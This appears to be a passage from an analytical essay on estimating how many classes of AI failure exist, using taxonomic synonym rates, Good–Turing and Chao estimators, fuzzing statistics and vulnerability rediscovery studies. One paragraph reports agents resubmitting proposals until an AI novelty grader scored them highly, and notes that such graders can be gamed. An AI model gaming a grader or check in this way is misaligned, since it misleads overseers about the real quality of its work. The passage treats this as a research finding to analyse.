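These percentages vary too much, even within biology, for any one of them to apply to AI. Early studies assumed that about a fifth of all species names were synonyms. Later work found rates from 7 to 80% among groups of insects and from 33 to 88% among seed plants, according to the University of Bristol. Rates also vary by taxonomist. Among the most productive namers of North American fossil mammals, the share of valid names ranged from 26 to 82%.

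How often experts notice synonyms also depends on how they work. The University of Bristol's *How taxonomic revisers work* distinguishes occasional comments on older names in ordinary papers, full revisions of a group, and complete catalogues. Experts reject more names in more comprehensive work, because they have to make decisions for a catalogue that they can avoid in an ordinary paper. Most papers on AI failures contain only occasional comments. The audit by Iyer and colleagues, which merged 6,366 mentions of attacks into 2,521 groups, was closer to a catalogue. Experts will reject many names in a year with such an audit and hardly any the next year, though the quality of the names has not changed.

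Naming habits can also change. The University of Bristol's *Fossil quality and naming dinosaurs* notes that if scientists are getting better at identifying new species, estimates based on past synonyms must account for this. In AI, duplicate names could become less or more common, since better search tools would prevent some while a rush of new authors would add others.

A more direct approach is to check a sample of names thoroughly and apply the result to the rest. The *Catalogue of Geadephaga (Coleoptera, Adephaga) of America, north of Mexico*, which lists ground beetles and their relatives, does something similar for the species and subspecies named by an author called Casey. Later experts had re-examined all but 65 of these, and only 13.1% of those they re-examined were still valid. The catalogue therefore estimates that about 50 of the 65 are synonyms, which is slightly more cautious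 than the 56 the percentage implies. This lowers its total from 2,612 to about 2,560.

Casey's re-examined names may not represent the others if experts started with the ones that looked doubtful. Choosing names at random avoids this problem. Suppose the compiler of the 100-report record picks 20 of the 50 single-use names at random and finds that 12 are synonyms. Applying that 60% to all 50 gives 30 synonyms, which happens to be correct. But with such a small sample, the true number could plausibly be from about 22 to 38, and the number of classes has the same range. Checking more names would narrow it.

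Some names will be neither clearly distinct nor clearly duplicates. Of 1,401 dinosaur species named by the end of 2004, experts regard 726 as invalid, but they classify only 230 of these as synonyms and another 340 as doubtful. AI failures described too vaguely to reveal their mechanism need a similar category. Counting such a failure as a separate class would raise the total without good evidence, and merging it with the nearest class would be a guess.

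### Merging by machine

A large record has too many pairs of names to compare by hand, so compilers use software. The safest kind looks names up in a list of known synonyms. To build an evolutionary tree of living mammals, *Inferring the mammal tree* used a list of 195,562 equivalent names to match genetic data to a master list of 5,513 species. Such a list covers only names that somebody has already judged equivalent, and the AI field has no list of comparable size.

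Software that compares wording can find duplicate names that no list contains. It catches abbreviations and spelling variants well, but it tends to fail on the cases that matter most here. It can miss that "length bias" and "letter inflation", two invented names, refer to the same class of failure, because they have no word in common. It can also match "prompt injection" with "SQL injection" because they share a word, although the two need different remedies. Comparing whole descriptions works better than comparing names, and the language models that Gupta and Pruthi tested did this well when given both papers.

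A high success rate on single pairs can still ruin a count, because most pairs of names are not synonyms. The record of 100 reports has 60 names and therefore 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs. Each of the ten common classes has four names, which form six pairs, so only 60 of the 1,770 are true synonyms. Suppose a program finds 90% of the true pairs and wrongly matches 2% of the others:

| | Pairs | Pairs the program matches |
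|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 60 | 54 |
| Different classes | 1,710 | 34 |

Nearly four in ten of the program's matches are wrong. The errors grow if the program also groups A, B and C together whenever A matches B and B matches C, because one false match then merges two whole classes. If the 34 false matches fell at random, they would typically reduce the 30 classes to fewer than ten.

Larger records tend to produce more false matches, since the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of names. The 2,521 groups that Iyer and colleagues arrived at form about 3.2 million pairs. A program that wrongly matched one pair in a thousand would produce over 3,000 false matches, more than the number of groups.

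The compiler can limit the damage by having the program propose matches and a person decide them. In the small record, this means a person reads 88 pairs instead of 1,770. Comparing each name with the written definition of a class also helps, because it prevents a chain of slightly different reports from gradually merging two classes.

Language models can also grade how new an idea is. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods to reduce failures such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks. To compare these proposals with human ones, the researchers asked three models to grade each idea twice on two scales from 1 to 100. The first scale measures how much an idea differs from published work, and the second measures how surprising it would be to researchers who know the literature.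 The graders had to search the web, name the papers they used for comparison, and look for earlier work that undercut the idea's novelty before giving a high score.

The rubric was written for training methods, but a compiler could adapt its first scale to failures.

| Score for difference | Meaning in the rubric | Possible use for a failure report |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Essentially identical to a published technique | Merge as a synonym |
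| 21–40 | Close variant with minor changes | File as a variant |
| 41–60 | Related, but with a substantive new component or combination | Let a person decide |
| 61–100 | Little or no close counterpart | Treat as a possible new class |

The rubric suits this purpose because graders judge the core mechanism of an idea and ignore novelty of application, so an adapted version would not count an old failure in a new product as a new class. The rubric also separates difference from surprise. Only difference affects the number of classes, because a failure can surprise experts without being new, as adversarial examples did in 2013.

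The grades need testing before anyone uses them for a count. All three graders were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and one, Claude Opus 4.8, also ran the agents whose proposals it graded. Six judgements from related models can agree because the models make the same mistakes, so averaging them may remove little of the error. A compiler should first have people and models sort the same sample of failure reports, then check how often the people and the models merge the same pairs.

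Authors could also learn to satisfy such a grader. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues let agents train a model only if Claude Sonnet 5 rated the proposed method above 60 for surprise. The agents could resubmit as often as they liked, and the winning methods received much higher novelty grades than those from unrestricted runs. The methods may really have been more original. But an author who can revise a paper until the software no longer matches it to an old failure can easily defeat the check, perhaps without intending to.

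### One name for several classes

Correcting for duplicate names lowers the total, but some names cover more than one class, so a compiler who makes only this correction will tend to finish too low. Avise and Walker (1999), in *Species realities and numbers in sexual vertebrates*, reviewed genetic studies of 252 vertebrate species and found that about 140 of them, or 56%, were clearly divided into two or more distinct groups. Most of these groups lived in different places. If each group counted as a species, the 252 names would cover at least 390 species.

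Many taxonomists would not count them all, since populations of one species can differ genetically. The example still shows that there can be as many missing classes as surplus names. Among AI failures, "jailbreak" is an obvious term to split, because it describes the attacker's goal and may cover several mechanisms.

The compiler should therefore look for names to split in the same pass as names to merge, checking a sample of large classes as well as a sample of single-use names. Missed and false merges can cancel in the total, but on a discovery curve they cancel only if they fall in the same period. Missed merges are likely to be most common among recent names. False merges do the most harm when a late class resembles an early one, because merging them removes the later discovery from the curve.

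### Where failures differ from species

A taxonomist who suspects that two names refer to one species can often compare the original specimens in a museum. Many of the AI systems in old failure reports no longer run anywhere, because companies have altered or withdrawn them. Someone counting failures then has only the two descriptions to compare, and may never be able to confirm some duplicates.

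The AI record is also very short. The papers that Iyer and colleagues collected cover a little over three years, whereas names of North American fossil mammals go back to the nineteenth century, so Alroy could see what happened to them over many decades. Three years of papers can show how many synonyms people notice within one or two years, but not how many take twenty. Quiring and colleagues, for example, connected adversarial examples with attacks on watermarks twenty years after the first of those attacks. An estimate of hidden synonyms that ignores such slow discoveries will be too low.

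Another difficulty is that a compiler of AI failures who has merged two attack names may never have a reason to separate them, whereas taxonomists regularly restore names that others have rejected. Without restorations, y is zero and so is the flux ratio, which implies that experts will eventually reject every name on the list. This result is absurd, and it arises because the model assumes that every valid name has the same chance of being rejected each year, however sound it is. Solow's assumption of a fixed stock of valid names avoids the problem, and so does checking a random sample.

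Finally, a change of definition can merge failure classes without anyone discovering a mistake. Taxonomists also disagree about what a species is, but their disagreement doesn't change the animals' ancestry. Mergers by redefinition, such as the one that brought the spam attacks of 2004 under "adversarial example", don't show how quickly people notice duplicates, so the compiler should exclude them when estimating that rate and apply the new definition to the whole record.

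## Correcting for search effort and copied findings

Even if someone compiling a record of failures merges every synonym and backdates every class, the resulting curve can still be misleading, because more searchers usually find more failures. In the hypothetical field below, testers double their hours every year.

| Year | Test hours | New classes | New classes per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
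| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 14 | 7 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 28 | 3.5 |

The number of new classes per year nearly triples, so a curve plotted against the calendar gets steeper throughout. But an hour of testing in the fourth year finds only about a third as many new classes as an hour in the first, so a curve of the same 72 classes plotted against total hours flattens. Software testers know this pattern well. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (Rescorla, 2005) cites an argument that testing a large system quickly brings diminishing returns once the most obvious faults are gone.

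Judging whether the field is running out of failures to find requires the number found per hour of testing. A company planning next year's repairs still needs the yearly total, because it has to deal with whatever testers find.

### Choosing a measure of effort

Few organisations publish their test hours, so compilers usually count papers instead and have to decide which ones to include. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed research on the limitations of language models in *LLLMs*. They gathered preprints from four areas of AI and selected those with any of 90 language-model keywords in the title or abstract. Between 2022 and 2024, the total number of preprints per year grew from 52,642 to 85,645, a factor of 1.6, while the number with a keyword grew from 5,726 to 27,700, a factor of 4.8. Work on limitations grew faster still and made up more than 30% of papers on language models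 by early 2025.

The choice of effort measure can reverse the result. The papers that Iyer and colleagues audited claimed 79 new attacks in 2023 and 243 in 2024. Dividing these counts by each of three measures of effort gives three different trends.

| Measure of effort | Claims per unit, 2023 | Claims per unit, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI preprints of all kinds | 1.2 | 2.8 | +138% |
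| 1,000 preprints with a language-model keyword | 5.9 | 8.8 | +48% |
| One paper in the attack collection | 1.76 | 1.25 | −29% |

Most AI preprints have nothing to do with attacks on language models, so the top row is a poor measure of the search for such attacks. The keyword helps only somewhat. Kostikova and colleagues used a language model to rate the abstracts that passed their keyword filter. It classified 19% as not mentioning language models and another 39% as mentioning a limitation only briefly, for instance to justify a new method.

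The attack collection is closest to the search, but it leaves out anyone who looked for a new attack, found none and published nothing. Its gaps are probably worst in the early years. They would exaggerate the rise in the other two rows, where the claims come from the collection but the preprints do not, and would affect the bottom row less. The bottom row's modest fall in yield therefore seems the most likely of the three trends. However, all three rows count claims of novelty, and most of the attacks claimed as new were variants.

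Counting researchers or attempts causes other problems. One person with an automated search can make more attempts in a night than a whole team could make by hand in a year, and most of those attempts will be nearly identical. Better tools also change what researchers can find in an hour of work.

Even with a perfect measure, the cause of a falling yield would be uncertain. There may be fewer failures left to find, or everybody may be looking in the same place.

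### Estimating what is left from the repeats

Repeated findings complicate a count of named failures, but they also help estimate how many classes of failure remain undiscovered. If independent searchers keep finding the same classes, few common ones can be left, whereas there are probably many more if nearly every searcher finds a different one.

The British statistician I. J. Good published the standard way to calculate this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Let n be the number of reports and f₁ the number of classes that appear in exactly one report. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next report shows a new class is

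f₁ / n.

This estimate works because a report's class is missing from all the other reports only if it appears once in the whole record. The share of reports whose class would be new to the rest is therefore f₁/n. The next report should have about the same chance of describing a new class, provided that it comes from the same kind of search.

The statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound on the number of classes that nobody has reported. If f₂ is the number of classes that appear exactly twice, the bound is

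f₁² / (2f₂).

The reasoning starts from a simple case in which every class is equally easy to find and turns up λ times on average. If the reports are independent, the standard model for rare events (the Poisson distribution) gives

f₁ / f₀ = λ and f₂ / f₁ = λ / 2,

where f₀ is the number of unseen classes. Eliminating λ leaves f₀ = f₁² / (2f₂). Real classes differ in how easy they are to find, and the unseen ones tend to be the hardest, so the true number is usually higher.

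### The 100 reports again

The invented record of 100 reports had 60 names, 50 of which appeared once. Merging the synonyms left 30 classes, ten with eight reports each and 20 with one. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next report therefore has a 50/100 = 0.5 chance of adding a new name but only a 20/100 = 0.2 chance of adding a new class.

Chao's formula cannot be used on the merged record because no class appears exactly twice, so the formula would divide by zero. The counts jump from one report to eight, which is suspicious because independent searchers would normally report some classes two to seven times.

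Now suppose the compiler learns that 50 of the 80 reports on the common classes are follow-ups by researchers who had read the first paper on a failure and tested another system for it. Such work can confirm that a failure is real, but it doesn't show how often a fresh search would find that class, because the researchers already knew what to look for. Without the follow-ups, 50 independent reports remain. Twenty classes appear once, five twice and five four times.

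| Version of the record | Reports | Appearing once | Chance that the next report is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names as published | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Synonyms merged | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Synonyms merged, follow-ups removed | 50 | 20 | 0.4 |

Chao's bound is now 20² / (2 × 5) = 40. At least 40 classes are unseen and 30 are known, so the record is less than half complete.

Renaming raises the estimate of what is left to find, and copying lowers it. A compiler who corrects only for renaming can therefore make the estimate far too low, as the fall from 0.5 to 0.2 shows. If every repeat in the record were a copy, only 30 independent reports would remain, each on a different class, and the estimate would be 1.

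These figures are rough because there are so few reports. The estimate of 0.4 could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 0.6. If three classes, rather than five, had appeared twice, with 20 still appearing once, Chao's bound would be 67 instead of 40.

Copies can also be hard to tell from independent findings. An author who cites the first paper may have started from it, or may have found the failure alone and come across the paper while writing up. The compiler can calculate the estimate with and without all such reports, and publish both results. For this record, the range would be 0.2 to 0.4.

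### Böhme's species of program behaviour

Software testing suits these estimates much better. *STADS*, by the computer scientist Marcel Böhme, applies them to fuzzers, programs that feed many automatically generated inputs to other software to see whether it misbehaves. Each input corresponds to an animal caught in a survey, and the behaviour it triggers to the animal's species.

Someone who has run a fuzzer for a week without finding a security flaw cannot conclude that there is none, and has little basis for deciding whether to run it for another week. Böhme uses the Good–Turing estimate to help with both questions. An input that exposed an unknown flaw would also show a new behaviour, so the chance of finding a new flaw cannot exceed the chance of seeing a new behaviour. If a million inputs produced ten behaviours that occurred only once, the chance that the next input exposes a new flaw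 is at most about 10 in a million.

The method assumes that rare behaviours already seen are a guide to those not yet seen. Böhme tested this by fuzzing six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as inputs accumulated. The result is preliminary but encouraging, because the fuzzer used the results of earlier inputs to select later ones rather than sampling at random, much as researchers follow up an attack that worked.

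*STADS* also distinguishes inputs that show exactly one species from inputs that can show several, which require a different statistical model. Papers on AI failures are often like the second kind, because one paper can report several failures. Someone compiling the record could enter each finding as a separate report, but findings from one team are not independent.

A fuzzer can log every input, including a behaviour it has seen a million times before. Researchers and journals rarely publish the equivalent.

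### Assumptions that AI failures strain

That missing log biases the estimate in the opposite direction to copying, because unpublished rediscoveries make the count of independent reports too low. If another 50 teams had independently found the ten common classes but published nothing because the failures were already known, the true number of independent reports would be 100, and the estimate would fall back from 0.4 to 0.2. Someone who has only the published papers can identify many of the copied findings but hardly any of the unpublished rediscoveries.

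The formulas also assume a fixed set of failures. New AI systems can fail in new ways, so the set grows while people search it. The 50 independent reports could hide such a change:

| Kind of system | Independent reports | Classes appearing once | Chance that the next report is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 40 | 12 | 0.3 |
| Agents | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Both | 50 | 20 | 0.4 |

The combined estimate is wrong for both kinds of system. If most of next year's reports are about agents, far more than 40% of them will be new. Estimating each kind separately helps, but it leaves fewer reports for each estimate, and it can't help with an unreleased product.

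*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that the Good–Turing estimate works however unevenly individuals are spread among species, so classes need not be equally easy to find. But the chance of finding a given class should stay about the same from one report to the next, and fashions in research change it. Kostikova and colleagues found that the share of language-model preprints about hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact, more than tripled in 2023, while the share about security risks rose by 163%. A class of security failure that appears only once in papers from 2022 may have been common in practice but unfashionable to study.

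The mix of topics changed less in the peer-reviewed conference papers than in the preprints, so conferences may be a steadier sample, although the topics were very broad.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Software security has unusually good data on rediscovery because governments have a practical interest in it. An intelligence agency that keeps a security flaw secret leaves the public exposed if someone else finds it. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, the American government's reviewers would rarely vote to disclose a flaw.

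How often flaws are rediscovered also affects whether they are worth searching for. If two searchers hardly ever find the same flaw, there must be so many that fixing one barely reduces what an attacker can find. Rescorla argued that finding and fixing flaws had little long-term value. Andy Ozment responded in 2005 with a count from Microsoft's security bulletins, which credited more than one finder for just under 8% of flaws.

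Two larger studies followed in 2017. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the research organisation RAND, draws on data about 207 exploits that a private group had built over 14 years. An exploit is code that makes use of a software flaw, and the software's makers did not know of these flaws when the group found them. Outsiders eventually found and disclosed about 40% of the flaws, but in a typical year they found only 5.76% of those still in the group's stockpile, and in a typical 90 days, 0.87%.

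Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked at serious flaws that people had reported to the makers of four products.

| Software | Flaws | Found by more than one party |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

Herr and colleagues rejected RAND's low rediscovery rates, especially the 90-day rate. In their data, people rediscovered 9.5% of Chrome flaws and 20.2% of Android flaws within three months. They also objected that outsiders could not check RAND's private data.

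Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that a skilled private group already had, and such a group may prefer flaws that are hard to find. Herr and colleagues instead measured how often any two parties reported the same flaw to its maker. Both measures could miss rediscoveries. Ablon and Bogart's RAND data could not reveal whether a rival agency had found the same flaw and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues' data could miss later rediscoveries because people mostly stop reporting a flaw once a repair is public, when they have little to gain from doing so.

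Part of the gap also comes from how RAND did the calculation. Ablon and Bogart estimated separately that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before outsiders disclose the flaw, assuming a constant risk. A constant risk of that size means that outsiders would expose

1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 13.5%

of the flaws in any one year. This is more than twice the published 5.76% and close to the rates that Herr's team found. The estimate of lifespan used only the 127 exploits with a known status and date of discovery. The yearly rate also took in exploits of unknown status, and it was a median across years that varied a great deal. The studies therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

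### What counts as independent

Herr and colleagues first relied on the label "duplicate" in Chrome's records to identify independent rediscoveries. But Google's own testing software had generated many of the duplicates, and others were several reports from one person. In a revised version, they counted a duplicate only if two different parties had reported the flaw. The rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points.

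For OpenSSL, the researchers had to rely on how the records joined people's names. They took "and" to mean that the people had worked together, and "&" to mean that each had found the flaw alone. The records also credited only one of the two teams that found Heartbleed, so that famous rediscovery is missing from the count.

Different parties can still influence one another. Herr and colleagues give the example of two well-known researchers who had published several flaws in one Microsoft security component. Anyone following their work would guess that the component had more, so a later discovery there would be new but not strictly independent.

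Shared tools raise a similar problem. Herr and colleagues count it as a rediscovery when two parties find a flaw with the same fuzzer. That makes sense for judging whether an attacker might also find the flaw, but it is less helpful for estimating how many flaws remain, because the overlap may only show what that fuzzer can find. Ablon and Bogart warn that even deeply buried flaws could have a high rate of rediscovery if everyone searches with the same techniques. In AI research, a hundred teams running the same automated jailbreak search would report many of the same failures, and their agreement would be little evidence about failures the search cannot find.

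Chrome's figures also show how far Chao's formula can go wrong when its assumptions fail. About a fifth of the 195 rediscovered flaws had more than two finders, so roughly 156 had exactly two, and 1,603 had only one. The formula gives

1,603² / (2 × 156) ≈ 8,200

serious flaws still unseen. Nobody should rely on that number. Repairing a flaw removes it from the browser and ends the reports of it, so many flaws with one finder never had much chance of getting a second. The formula suits failure classes better than individual flaws, because a class usually survives the repair of any one product. People kept reporting new cases of prompt injection after companies had patched earlier ones.

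### When some of the findings are false

All of these estimates assume that each report describes a real failure. A false report usually appears only once, which makes it especially likely to distort the estimates. If five of the 20 classes appearing once in the invented record were not real failures, the Good–Turing estimate would fall from 0.4 to 15/45, or 0.33, and Chao's bound would fall from 40 to about 22.

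*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models an AI system that generates possible discoveries, checks them imperfectly and retrains on those that pass. The paper is a mathematical theory of discovery and does not deal with failure reports, but researchers who publish, review and build on each other's work form a similar loop.

In the model, M is the share of candidates that are both valid and new, and U is the share that are invalid. The check accepts a valid candidate with probability r and an invalid one with probability δ. When discoveries are rare, the number of false additions for each true one is about

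δU / (rM).

As the easy discoveries run out, M shrinks and the ratio grows, even if the check gets no worse. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap.

Renamed failures would make the trap worse. In the model, a repeat discovery is always recognised as old, but in practice reviewers sometimes accept a known failure as new. For example, reviewers might receive 1,000 reports at each of three stages. They accept 90% of the real, new failures and mistakenly accept 2% of all other reports as new.

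| Stage | Real and new | Real but already known | Not real | Share of accepted discoveries that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 200 | 300 | 500 | 8% |
| Middle | 50 | 450 | 500 | 30% |
| Late | 10 | 490 | 500 | 69% |

The reviewers are equally careful at every stage, but by the last stage most of the discoveries they accept are false. A record can therefore keep growing at a reasonable rate after real discoveries have almost stopped.

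Avestimehr and colleagues also show that the Good–Turing estimate, when applied to one batch of results, measures only the variety in that batch. If no failure appears twice among this year's papers, the estimate f₁/n is 1, even if all of those failures have been known for a decade. Anyone compiling the record should therefore use all of it, even though it mixes older search methods with current ones.

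Feedback can narrow the search too. In the model, a system that retrains on its accepted results may settle on its early discoveries and never find others it could once have reached. Continually pulling it back towards its original range prevents this, and human guidance can too. Research on jailbreaks could narrow in the same way if most teams start from GCG. Repeats would accumulate and the Good–Turing estimate would fall, even though many classes remained undiscovered. Having some testers work without the list of known attacks would be a useful check.

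The paper's result on cost applies to searches in which a few discoveries are easy to find and a long series of others is progressively harder. If the chance of finding each discovery falls as a power of its rank, with an exponent α greater than 1, the total cost of D different discoveries grows in proportion to

D^α.

With α = 2, going from 30 classes to 60 takes four times as much total searching. The hypothetical testers who doubled their hours every year roughly follow such a law, with α at about 1.4. Under this law, the yield keeps falling even if the supply of rare failures is endless, so a falling yield alone doesn't show that a list is nearly complete.
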